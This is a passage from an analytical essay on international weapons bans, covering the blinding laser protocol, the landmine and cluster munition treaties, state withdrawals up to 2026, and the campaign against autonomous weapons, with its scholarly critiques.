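The protocol entered into force in July 1998 and has 111 parties, according to the UN's treaty list, *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*. They include every country that campaigners or reporters named in 1995 as researching blinding lasers: Britain, China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. A ban without these countries would have protected few soldiers. The United States was the last of the eight to join, in January 2009, more than 13 years after Perry's announcement.

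The dates on which states joined do not look like a norm cascade. In the five years to the end of 2000, 56 parties joined. The total passed a third of the world's states in 2002, roughly where Finnemore and Sikkink would expect adoption to speed up, but it slowed down. Only 33 more joined in the next eight years, and 11 have joined since 2010. A country with no prospect of owning or facing such a weapon has little reason to hurry, and only members of the parent convention can join. That convention has 128 parties, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a table from the UN disarmament office (UNODA). Seventeen of them, including South Korea, have not accepted the laser protocol. Iran, North Korea and Syria are outside the convention, although Iran spoke in favour of a laser ban in 1994.

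No party has withdrawn from the ban, and the ICRC regards it as customary law, which would bind the countries that never joined.

The ban also seems to have been obeyed. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof reported that, 20 years after the ban, no party had ever violated it and no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict, though the paper is otherwise sceptical of the ban's wider value. An earlier report casts doubt on the claim that the ban came before any use. Ratnasabapathy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (1995) described an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded him. At the time, the ICRC counted him among the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. Yet in 1998 it welcomed the protocol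 as the first ban since 1868 to come before a weapon reached the battlefield, a claim that also overlooks the 1899 ban on gas shells.

Behaviour changed most clearly in October 1995, while delegates were still in Vienna. On 5 October, a week before the conference adopted the protocol, the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the Laser Countermeasure System. The army had developed and tested the weapon and had hoped to begin full production that summer. The Pentagon gave it up even though the protocol's text might have allowed it to keep the weapon, which it had described as a tool for use against optics. At a briefing, officials explained that Perry wanted the United States to lead by "swearing off" lasers intended to blind people. Norinco apparently withdrew its laser from the market too.

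The selection effect still explains part of this record. Crootof, drawing partly on similar work by the legal scholar Sean Watts, lists features that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, and blinding lasers have many of them. Governments knew exactly what they were giving up, no army depended on the weapon, and other tools could do much the same job. The United States gave up a real weapon, but it could still lawfully use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, as its forces did in Iraq.

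### Dazzlers and high-energy lasers

Governments have adopted no later treaty that restricts dazzlers or high-energy lasers. They also haven't agreed to the "total prohibition" of blinding lasers that the 1995 conference recognised was needed, although it suggested that later meetings consider banning production and stockpiling. Review conferences since then have asked governments to keep the effects of lasers under consideration and, in 2016, reminded them to take precautions.

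Campaigners have tried to widen the discussion. In 2017 the British group Article 36 put forward *Directed Energy Weapons*, a paper on all weapons that do damage with concentrated energy, with recommendations for the convention's members. In its 2021 submission, *Views and Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference*, the ICRC observed that dazzlers and high-energy lasers had both developed significantly since the protocol entered into force, and asked for further work on the protocol, perhaps as a specific agenda item.

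At a UN disarmament office webinar in 2022, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch suggested that fear of reopening negotiations had kept governments from discussing the protocol in depth. Peter Herby, a disarmament consultant, thought governments could address dazzling at a review conference without changing the text, according to the office's summary. The convention's members also decide by consensus, which makes any new restriction difficult. In November 2026, American and Russian opposition again kept them from agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

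Armed forces have meanwhile put both kinds of laser into service. The US Navy installed an experimental laser that could burn drones and small boats on the USS Ponce in 2014. A few years later it began fitting destroyers with a laser that dazzles the cameras on drones. Israel's defence ministry delivered Iron Beam, a laser for shooting down rockets and drones, to its armed forces in December 2025. In 1996 Doswald-Beck found it hard to imagine that governments would field anti-optics lasers, because these endangered eyesight more than any other kind. She did not foresee that many of the optics would be on drones.

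Dazzlers are closer to what the protocol bans. Any laser that blinds a person temporarily at one distance will blind them permanently at a shorter one, so an operator who misjudges the range can cause the injury the ban is meant to prevent. An operator's explanation for using a laser is also hard to check. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew with a laser in the South China Sea. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that the Chinese crew had used hand-held devices to measure the Philippine ship's distance and speed and to signal directions. Both countries have joined Protocol IV, which prohibits neither dazzling nor measuring.

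Article 2 is the only part of the protocol that reaches beyond blinding weapons, because its precautions also apply to dazzlers, rangefinders and high-energy lasers. There are some signs that concern for eyesight affected equipment. During the talks, a few delegations mentioned eye-safe rangefinders as a practical measure, and Doswald-Beck notes that some states were already introducing them. These devices typically use a wavelength that the front of the eye absorbs before it reaches the retina. But if armies were already adopting them in 1995, the protocol cannot be the original cause. Armies also had their own reason to want them, since they train with rangefinders around their own soldiers. The cancelled American rifle laser is the clearest case of a government dropping a design because of the danger to eyes, though that laser was close to the banned category. In 2021 the ICRC was still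 encouraging governments to share their policies on precautions.

The ban on blinding lasers has applied to more governments over time, but it has not led to limits on any other laser weapon. The protocol's final wording may be part of the reason. In 1994 the ICRC had proposed a broad rule, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have stated what was wrong with the weapon. Several governments refused to ban blinding without naming a type of weapon, and the adopted protocol gives no general reason for the ban. Some delegations declared that they would interpret it as including the broader rule anyway. When Sweden joined, it repeated its view that using lasers to blind soldiers was already illegal.

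### Does the ban make other lasers look acceptable?

Crootof points out that the protocol lets a soldier use a laser to kill an enemy but not to blind him permanently, and calls the distinction "morally bizarre". *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on the legal website Just Security, goes further and argues that bans on particular weapons push armies towards deadlier ones that remain lawful. Its author questions whether it is better to be dead than blind. The post's main example is tear gas, which governments may use against rioters but not against enemy soldiers in a trench. Yet in 1991 American tanks fitted with ploughs lawfully buried Iraqi soldiers alive in their trenches.

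Chris Jochnick and Roger Normand had already made a broader criticism of the laws of war in their 1994 article *The Legitimation of Violence*. They argued that governments have written these laws to suit military needs, forbidding little that armies wanted to do. They also argued that the laws legitimize the violence they permit, so a government can answer moral criticism by showing that it obeyed the rules. By their argument, a ban helps legitimize whatever it leaves out, even if nobody ever breaks it.

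They wrote a year before Protocol IV, but the protocol offers them some support. Article 3 refers to the "legitimate military employment" of lasers. When a few delegations questioned the word "legitimate" during the talks, they were told that lasers had correct and appropriate uses on the battlefield. Perry likewise defended all other lasers when he announced his policy against blinding ones. Campaigners then narrowed their own demands. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch had called on all countries to stop developing any tactical laser weapon that might be used to blind. Twenty years later, in *Precedent for Preemption*, it presented the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons. It offered the survival of other laser technology as proof that such a ban need not hold back legitimate uses, an argument that a maker of dazzlers could also use.

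None of this shows that the ban helped bring the other lasers into service. Armies used rangefinders and target designators long before 1995, and they have wanted high-energy lasers mainly as a defence against drones and missiles. Most governments had barely heard of laser weapons before the campaign, so there was no strong opposition to dazzlers for the ban to weaken. Governments were also moving away from a wider ban, and the wider proposals failed before the narrow one passed. The legitimation argument would be much stronger if governments had been moving towards a wider ban and had stopped once they had Protocol IV.

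The main reply to critics of the ban's narrow scope is that the limits helped win over reluctant states. Michael Matheson, who had led the American delegation to the UN talks on conventional weapons, said at the 2022 webinar that restricting the protocol to permanent and serious blindness had this effect. The negotiating record supports him. Britain and the United States resisted even a rule against misusing ordinary lasers, and the majority that wanted more could not outvote them because the conference required consensus. Fifteen governments accepted the result but said they regretted that it was not stricter.

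The "better dead than blind" objection assumes that a soldier who is forbidden to blind an enemy will kill him instead. That may sometimes be true, but an army with blinding lasers would have kept its rifles, and it could have blinded people it would not otherwise have hit. The ICRC's experts also expected cheap, portable lasers to reach criminals, terrorists and repressive governments, which might use them on crowds. Many of those victims would probably not have been injured otherwise.

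Nobody can count the injuries that the ban prevented, because nobody knows how widely armies would have used the weapon. The Just Security post argues that governments should drop weapon-specific bans and insist on the general principles of the law of war, such as avoiding unnecessary suffering. The United States took that approach to blinding lasers until 1995. Its lawyers applied the general principles and concluded that blinding soldiers was lawful, and the army kept developing the rifle-mounted laser.

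## From landmines to cluster munitions, 1997 to 2026

The conference that adopted the blinding laser ban had met mainly to deal with landmines. It worked by consensus, and in May 1996 it disappointed campaigners by agreeing on stricter rules that still let armies lay anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited the governments that wanted a full ban to negotiate one by themselves. They met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for South Korea, but the others refused and adopted the Mine Ban Treaty without American support.

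In 2008, many of the governments and campaigners behind the 1997 landmine ban secured a ban on cluster munitions in much the same way. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. The Convention on Cluster Munitions is the clearest modern case of a ban on one weapon helping to produce a ban on another.

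### How the mine ban helped

Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and the demining charity MAG helped found the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Human Rights Watch also co-founded the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003 (Human Rights Watch, 2026), and the two coalitions later merged. In December 2026 MAG described the cluster munitions convention as "inspired by" the mine ban.

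The campaigners also reused their main argument. Many submunitions fail to explode when they land, and they lie in fields and villages until somebody disturbs them. Between 1964 and 1973 American aircraft dropped about 270 million submunitions on Laos. Roughly 30% failed, which left an estimated 80 million in the ground, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026). Campaigners could describe these as landmines dropped from the air, and ask governments that had renounced landmines how they could defend cluster munitions. Few attempts at grafting have had such a simple comparison to use, and Handicap International, now usually called Humanity & Inclusion, still makes it. Its *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) describes unexploded submunitions as having "the effect of landmines".

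The drafters also copied Article 1 of the landmine treaty almost word for word. In both versions, governments promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer it, or to help anyone else do so. Both treaties give governments ten years to clear contaminated land, with extensions possible, and provide for help to survivors, which the cluster convention covers in more detail.

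The choice of forum followed the same pattern. In November 2006 several governments asked the consensus-based conference on conventional weapons to negotiate on cluster munitions, but the major military powers refused. Norway announced its own talks. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, and in May 2008, 107 governments adopted one in Dublin. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a Canadian study of such campaigns, notes that weaker agreements came before every humanitarian disarmament treaty it examined. For cluster munitions, the weaker agreement was a 2003 protocol that required governments to clean up unexploded weapons but did not ban any weapons.

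The United States and other military powers later tried to bring the subject back to the consensus forum. In 2011 they supported a protocol that would have prohibited only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 governments blocked it because they feared it would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable. The consensus rule that had frustrated campaigners in 1996 and 2006 helped them this time.

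The mine ban was not the only cause of the ban on cluster munitions. In the last days of its 2006 war with Hezbollah, Israel fired so many cluster munitions into southern Lebanon that UN officials estimated up to a million unexploded submunitions there. The governments that met in Oslo six months later might have acted on that evidence alone. However, evidence of harm at least as strong had not been enough in 1974, when Sweden and several other governments proposed a ban on anti-personnel cluster warheads after the bombing of Indochina. By 2006 campaigners had the mine ban treaty to copy, an experienced organisation and proof that a ban could work without the great powers. The end of the Cold War had also made agreement easier, so comparing 1974 with 2006 cannot isolate the effect of the mine ban.

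Britain is some evidence that the campaign moved a reluctant government. Britain had fired cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, and it went to Dublin hoping to keep two types. Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up both during the talks, under pressure from campaigners, retired generals and the press. It is harder to show that the landmine precedent itself persuaded him.

The mine ban did not spread to anti-vehicle mines, the most similar weapon. Its definition excludes them, and governments spent years discussing limits on them in the consensus forum. Those governments failed to agree in November 2006, at the same conference that refused to negotiate on cluster munitions. Armies valued anti-vehicle mines more than anti-personnel mines, and no campaign of comparable size opposed them.

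### The exemption for weapons that find their own targets

In Oslo in 2007, governments promised to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", which left room to argue that some did not. Several governments wanted to protect weapons they owned. In Dublin they settled on a broad definition with a short list of exceptions. The list includes smoke and flare dispensers and, under Article 2(2)(c), any munition that meets all five of the conditions designed to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions".

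The first three conditions mostly deal with the wide area that a cluster munition hits. To qualify, a weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, whereas an ordinary cluster shell holds dozens and some rockets hundreds. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, which rules out the bomblets that armies scattered in the greatest numbers and that children pick up. Each must also be able to detect and engage a single target object, which requires a sensor and so excludes submunitions that explode wherever they fall.

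The last two conditions deal with duds. Each submunition must have an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it does not hit a target. It must also deactivate itself electronically, for instance when a battery runs out, so that it becomes harmless if the first mechanism fails. The negotiators had reason to distrust simpler devices, such as the burning self-destruct fuse in Israel's M85 submunition. Makers claimed that very few would fail, but clearance workers in Lebanon found a failure rate closer to one in ten.

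The table compares three kinds of weapon with these conditions. The M483A1 is an American artillery shell of the older kind. The CBU-105 is an American bomb whose submunitions search for vehicles. SMArt 155, from Germany, and BONUS, from Sweden and France, are artillery shells whose submunitions also search for vehicles.

| Condition | M483A1 | CBU-105 | SMArt 155 and BONUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | No, 88 | No, 40 | Yes, 2 |
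| Each over four kilograms | No, about 0.2 kg | No, about 3.4 kg | Yes |
| Each detects and engages a single target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Status under the convention | Banned | Banned | Lawful |

A SMArt 155 or BONUS shell releases two submunitions high above the target area. Each spins as it falls and scans the ground below with infrared and other sensors. If it detects an armoured vehicle, it fires a metal slug through the roof, and if it finds none, it destroys itself. Many definitions of an autonomous weapon would cover these submunitions because they select a vehicle without the gunner choosing which one, though each searches only a small patch of ground for a few seconds.

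Both shells predate the exemption, so it cannot have prompted their invention. Engineers began work on them in the 1980s, when NATO planners expected to face columns of Soviet tanks, and both were in production by the early 2000s. Germany, France and Sweden each had one or other of the shells in their arsenals when they took part in the Dublin talks. The conditions fit the shells well because these governments helped to write them.

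The convention may still have favoured these shells afterwards. It removed cheaper alternatives from the arsenals of every party, and manufacturers can now advertise the shells as compliant with a humanitarian treaty. The US Army began buying BONUS in the late 2010s, while looking to replace its older cluster shells. Germany has sent SMArt 155 shells to Ukraine, in keeping with its obligations under the convention. The United States, which is not bound by it, has sent older cluster shells.

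However, most armies that gave up cluster munitions did not switch mainly to weapons that find their own targets. Britain, France and Germany replaced the bomblet-carrying rockets in their launchers with guided rockets that carry a single warhead. The American army chose a warhead that throws out tungsten fragments. In 2016, after orders fell and criticism of the CBU-105's use in Yemen grew, its American maker, Textron, announced that it would stop producing the bomb. The CBU-105's submunitions found their own targets but were too light and too numerous for the exemption. On this evidence, the exemption kept two existing shells acceptable and probably helped to sell them, but it did not shift the industry towards weapons that find their own targets.

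### Who joined, and who still uses them

The convention has 112 parties, and 12 more governments have signed but not ratified it (Mines Action Canada 2026, reporting the main results of the Cluster Munition Coalition's annual Monitor). About 57% of the world's states are parties, well above the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect adoption to speed up.

Support did grow faster around that point, but this happened during the negotiations. The 46 governments that made the promise in Oslo were about a quarter of all states, and the 107 that adopted the text fifteen months later were more than half. Support then grew more slowly. By the time the convention entered into force in August 2010, 108 governments had signed it, and only 17 others have joined in the sixteen years since. ICRC (2025) counted three ratifications since 2020. The latest state to join, Vanuatu, became the 112th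 party on 1 March 2026.

The states that campaigners most needed have not joined the convention. Eighteen countries still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to, and none has joined. They include China, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye and the United States, though Türkiye insists that it has stopped producing them. The Cluster Munition Coalition found evidence of new production in nine of the 18 in the latest reporting period, from mid-2025 to mid-2026.

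The parties' behaviour has changed a great deal. They have destroyed all the stocks they declared, nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. None is confirmed to have used, produced or transferred cluster munitions since joining. Many never owned the weapons or faced an enemy they might have used them against, so their restraint is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. Britain and France provide stronger evidence because they owned large stocks and have fought since joining. Iraq also fought Islamic State after joining.

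Mali may become the first exception. Investigators have not confirmed who used cluster munitions in the north of the country in May 2026. Mine Action Review, a project that assesses clearance work, thinks Africa Corps, the Russian force that supports Mali's army, may have supplied them. It argues that Mali would be in breach even if Africa Corps had fired them, because a party is responsible for the foreign forces it hires.

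Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, the second-highest total since the Monitor began recording. Civilians made up 87% of those whose status researchers could establish, and 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine. Five countries, all outside the convention, used the weapon in the latest reporting period: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and unexploded remnants caused 117. The comparison with landmines, which did much to win the ban, applies only to the harm from remnants, although remnants will go on injuring people long after the attacks end.

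### Does the stigma restrain governments outside the convention?

Campaigners have long claimed that the ban restrains countries that never joined. Five years after the convention took effect, the British group Article 36 wrote in *Preventing human suffering from cluster bombs* that there was "little doubt" it had made use much less likely. The same year, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch (2015) pointed to other countries' strong reaction to new use as a sign that the stigma was growing. But condemnation shows what the critics believe, not whether the ban changes what users of the weapons do.

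US policy at first gave some support to the claim. In June 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. American forces have hardly used the weapon since the invasion of Iraq in 2003. But in 2017, with no adequate replacement ready, the Pentagon dropped the deadline.

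President Biden then agreed in July 2023 to send cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary ones. He called the decision very difficult. Officials said that the American shells left far fewer duds than Russian ones, and that Ukraine had promised in writing to keep them out of towns and to record where it fired them. Britain, Canada and Spain publicly distanced themselves from the decision. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, these justifications are evidence of a norm. The norm may also have delayed the decision and led to the conditions on it, but it did not prevent the transfer.

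Those transfers continued in 2024, and some passed through at least one party to the convention, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *CMC Statement on Universalization* (2025). Article 21 lets parties take part in military operations with countries that use cluster munitions, but governments disagree about whether it also lets them allow transit. The article also obliges parties to discourage the use of these weapons, which is awkward for a government that lets them cross its territory.

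American policy has since moved further from the norm. In September 2025 an Israeli manufacturer received a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the US Department of Defense, although Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known producer had stopped. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the convention, and Russia cast the only other vote against. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the German summary of the Monitor, reports that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye. Turkish, American and Bulgarian companies would handle the delivery, although Bulgaria is a party to the convention.

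Thailand is harder to reconcile with the claim because it had seemed sympathetic to the convention. It regularly voted for the UN resolution and had attended the convention's meetings as an observer. Its only earlier recorded use of cluster munitions was in a border dispute with Cambodia in 2011. When the two countries fought again in 2025, Thailand used them again, and a military spokesperson confirmed it, according to Mines Action Canada. Its UN votes had not bound it to anything and were a poor guide to what it would do in a war.

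These cases do not prove that the stigma has no effect. Nobody can count the attacks that governments outside the convention decided against, and a weapon is harder to use when a government has to defend it publicly. The record fits a modest claim, that the stigma makes cluster munitions more politically damaging and that governments accept the damage when they badly need shells. The last four years offer poor support for the claim that the stigma makes use "much less likely".

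### Governments that left

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It had given notice the previous September, citing security concerns as tensions with Russia rose. According to the ICRC, no state had previously withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty. Lithuania had declared no stockpile when it joined, so the ban had little practical effect on it until it began to plan for a war with Russia.

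Later that month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban too, and Finland soon decided to do the same. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 and those of Finland and Poland in early 2026, according to *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Governments had built the cluster ban on the mine ban, and Lithuania, the first country to leave the cluster ban, soon left the mine ban as well.

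Russia's war against Ukraine is enough to explain both Lithuania's exit from the cluster convention and the five countries' exits from the mine ban. All five border Russia and gave the war as their reason, though Lithuania's first exit may have made leaving easier to contemplate. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined the cluster convention, so every country that left the mine ban was by then outside both bans. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in both. The five left openly, through the procedure the treaty provides, rather than quietly laying mines in breach of it, which suggests they still took the obligation seriously.

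The cluster convention's parties held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. The draft declaration, *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026), expressed deep regret at the withdrawal and concern that it "may create a precedent". It condemned the use of cluster munitions by any actor under any circumstances and described them all, "without exceptions", as prohibited. That phrase does not cover SMArt 155 and BONUS, since the convention does not define them as cluster munitions.

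According to a Cambodian official in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026), the conference condemned any use of the weapons by any party. The delegates also agreed on a new five-year action plan, which CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) praises for its new and stronger commitments on climate and the environment. Cambodia estimated that Thai forces had scattered six to seven million submunitions on its territory. It attended the conference but has not yet joined the convention, though its recent experience of the weapons would seem to make it an obvious candidate.

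### Explosive weapons in towns and cities

Campaigners had meanwhile turned to a much broader issue, the use of bombs, shells and rockets in populated areas. Several groups from the cluster campaign, including Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, helped form a new coalition and reused that campaign's argument about weapons that hit a wide area with civilians in it. They added what Project Ploughshares calls "reverberating effects", such as the illness that follows when shelling cuts off a hospital's power or a city's water. An attempt to take up the subject in the consensus forum failed in 2016. Ireland, which had hosted the final talks on cluster munitions, then led separate negotiations.

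The result is a political declaration, which governments endorsed in Dublin in November 2022. It is not a treaty and bans nothing. Governments that endorse it commit their armed forces to policies that help avoid civilian harm, including by "restricting or refraining as appropriate" from using explosive weapons in populated areas when they expect such use to harm civilians. The phrase "as appropriate" lets each army decide when to restrict or refrain from that use.

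A ban was never likely, because every modern army depends on artillery and air-dropped bombs, whereas many could do without cluster munitions. The United States endorsed the weaker text, though it had rejected both earlier treaties. Ninety states have endorsed the declaration, only a few more than the 80 or so that did in 2022. Russia and Israel have not. SIPRI found that armies still used explosive weapons widely in populated areas in 2025, with particularly devastating effects in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine.

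## Attempts to extend weapons bans to autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The campaign against autonomous weapons included people who had already won bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Researchers had warned about such weapons since the early 2000s, but few governments took an interest until Human Rights Watch adopted the cause in 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and by 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. The campaigners lobbied the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who had banned blinding lasers in 1995. The members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 but, as of 2026, have not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

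### The laser ban as a model

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch asked the convention's members to ban autonomous weapons as they had banned blinding lasers, and compared the two debates point by point. In 1995 several speakers had called blinding lasers abhorrent. Human Rights Watch connected this to the Martens Clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague conference. Where no treaty covers a situation, the clause protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch thought letting a machine decide whom to kill offended both.

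In July 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become cheap and widespread, the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Governments had once feared the same of laser weapons. Defenders of autonomous weapons said that the existing laws of war were enough. A similar argument had arisen in 1995, when India and Sweden believed that those laws already forbade deliberate blinding but still wanted a protocol on blinding lasers. Sweden explained that a general principle does not settle whether a particular new weapon is lawful.

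To reassure governments, Human Rights Watch promised that a new ban would stay within its own subject, as the laser ban had, while also asking them to treat the laser ban as a reason for a much larger one. These positions are compatible because a treaty with a narrow text can still be a persuasive example. But the laser protocol gives no general reason for its ban, so it offered campaigners little to argue from beyond proof that governments had once banned a weapon before armies used it.

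Human Rights Watch conceded that a blinding laser is one type of weapon and would have changed war very little, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that could transform it. It concluded that this made a ban on autonomous weapons even more urgent, but the difference is also the best reason to expect armed forces to resist one. Human Rights Watch proposed that governments agree in December 2016 to negotiate and finish within a year or two. That December, governments created a Group of Governmental Experts with authority only to discuss the subject.

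### Twelve features of weapons that governments will ban

Crootof replied later the same month. She agreed that governments needed new rules but thought the laser ban was a poor guide to what they would accept. She used the history of weapons law to list twelve features that make a ban more likely to succeed, and asked how many of them autonomous weapons have.

| A ban is more likely to succeed if | Autonomous weapons, as Crootof saw them in 2015 |
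|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Uniquely effective where people could not survive or react in time |
| Armies have other means to a similar end | Often not, for the same reason |
| The weapon resembles familiar ones | No other weapon acts so independently |
| Governments have regulated it, or something like it, before | No history of related regulation |
| It is unlikely to disrupt armies or societies | Significant potential for disruption |
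| Armies have not yet adopted it | Some already use it |
| It causes superfluous injury | It need not |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | Armies can use it in a discriminate way |
| It is notorious enough to mobilise the public | Yes |
| Governments are committed to regulating it | Most states that develop or use it are uninterested or opposed |
| The ban has a clear and narrow scope | Nobody agrees where "full" autonomy begins |
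| Others can identify violations | Extremely difficult, partly because autonomy is hidden |

Crootof judged that one of twelve features, the public's alarm, favours a ban, and that the other eleven are irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable. Crootof compared autonomous weapons to crossbows and submarines, which earlier authorities had tried and failed to prohibit.

Part of the list comes from a parallel study, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts 2015), which surveyed weapons from poison to nuclear bombs and found six traits that affect whether governments accept limits. They are the weapon's effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat the wounds, how far it disrupts the existing order, and its notoriety. Watts thinks effectiveness probably matters most, particularly "access", the ability to reach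 enemies whom other weapons cannot. Governments have been especially reluctant to restrict aircraft, submarines and other means of delivering weapons because these improve access.

That hurts the prospects of a ban on autonomous weapons, which Crootof describes as primarily delivery systems. The trait concerning wounds does not favor a ban either. Governments readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect because such fragments make ordinary surgery ineffective, but a missile causes the same wound whether a person or a computer chose the target.

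The lists have limits as predictors. Counting features wrongly treats them as equally important. Landmines would have scored badly because armies worldwide had laid them for decades and considered them indispensable, yet most governments banned them. Watts acknowledges this and credits patient lobbying for the ban, though he adds that the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. Effectiveness is also hard to judge independently of the outcome. Watts suggests that governments gave up gas partly because it had not proved decisive in the First World War, but nobody could have known that in 1899, when they first renounced it.

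Watts noted that limits on a weapon's use may succeed where a ban would fail. Efforts to regulate bombing, for example, shifted from restricting aircraft to restricting the choice of targets. Crootof recommended a framework treaty with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation, and supported Human Rights Watch's call for an expert group.

### A function rather than an object

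Rosert and Sauer, who wanted the campaign against autonomous weapons to succeed, made the most systematic criticism of it in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020). They compared how it and the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines described the problem, mobilised supporters and pressed governments, and chose a forum. They found that the new campaign mobilised people well, in much the same way as the earlier ones, but had weaknesses in its description of the problem and its choice of forum, both of which it had largely copied from them.

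Earlier campaigners had a simple message about a specific weapon, such as that mines maim civilians or that lasers blind soldiers. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. The same drone may choose its own target on one mission and wait for an operator's order on the next, and an observer on the ground could not tell the difference. Autonomous weapons also have no typical victim to photograph and cause no distinctive injury. The campaigners' name for them, "killer robots", attracted attention but made them sound like science fiction, so opponents could call the talks premature. Sweden had met the same reaction to lasers in the 1980s.

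It was also harder to graft a ban on autonomous weapons onto existing law. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had relied on the established rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians. The new campaign made the same argument about machines, but better sensors and software may weaken it, and even opponents of autonomous weapons accept that an army could sometimes use them lawfully. These weapons do violate the principle of meaningful human control over the use of force, a phrase that came from the campaign group Article 36. But that principle was also new, and governments had not made it binding law. The existing treaties could even help opponents of a ban, since the cluster munitions convention exempts some shells that find their own targets.

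Rosert and Sauer therefore advised the campaign to argue mainly from human dignity, an objection that technical progress cannot remove. They proposed that governments accept a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of banning a category of weapon. They also advised against leaving the convention as the mine campaigners had done, because only 30 of its members supported a ban and no government had taken the lead as Canada and Norway once did. Campaigners could instead ask members to decide by majority, which the convention's text arguably permits.

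The campaign has partly moved in the direction Rosert and Sauer suggested. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to attack people, and limiting the rest. Many governments now favour a similar mix. Members still decide by consensus, however. Rosert and Sauer admit that three cases cannot show how much each part of a strategy matters, and the events of 2026 suggest that the forum mattered more than the campaign's message.

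### What armies were already doing

While diplomats debated definitions, armed forces kept building and using weapons with more automatic functions. Bode and Huelss argue that armies set norms through such practice before any treaty does. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and officers and engineers decide what is appropriate as they design and operate each system. Britain defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction", a standard that hardly any weapon in service would meet.

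Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, calls the commitment to human control a "soft legal norm", meaning that governments have accepted it in non-binding documents. She cites the principles that the Geneva expert group adopted in 2019, a call to action from a 2023 international summit on military AI, and an American political declaration of the same year. None of these documents defines how much control is enough, and Bode looks for the answer in three kinds of system that armies already use.

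The oldest weapons with autonomous functions are air defence systems, which 89 states operate. Since the 1960s, designers have automated the detection and tracking of incoming missiles because people react too slowly. An operator may sit idle for hours and then have a few seconds to decide whether to fire. Bode links this role to the downing of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

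Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive onto a target, are in service with at least 15 militaries. The models Bode studied can stay airborne for 15 minutes to six hours, and the operator may not know at launch where the weapon will strike. Many appear able to attack without a person's approval, even if their makers say a person always gives it. The third group, decision-support software, suggests targets or courses of action to commanders. A person still decides, but may trust the software too readily or have little time to question it. Bode concludes that armies have come to accept reduced human control as appropriate, without anyone deliberately choosing it.

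Her evidence clearly shows that control is often thin, but it is less clear that governments now regard thin control as right. They may be falling short of a standard they still hold. The Turkish manufacturer STM, for example, had advertised its Kargu-2 drone as having an autonomous mode. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the drone to attack fighters autonomously the year before, and STM then insisted that an operator performs every mission. STM would have had less reason to deny autonomous attacks if it saw nothing wrong with them.

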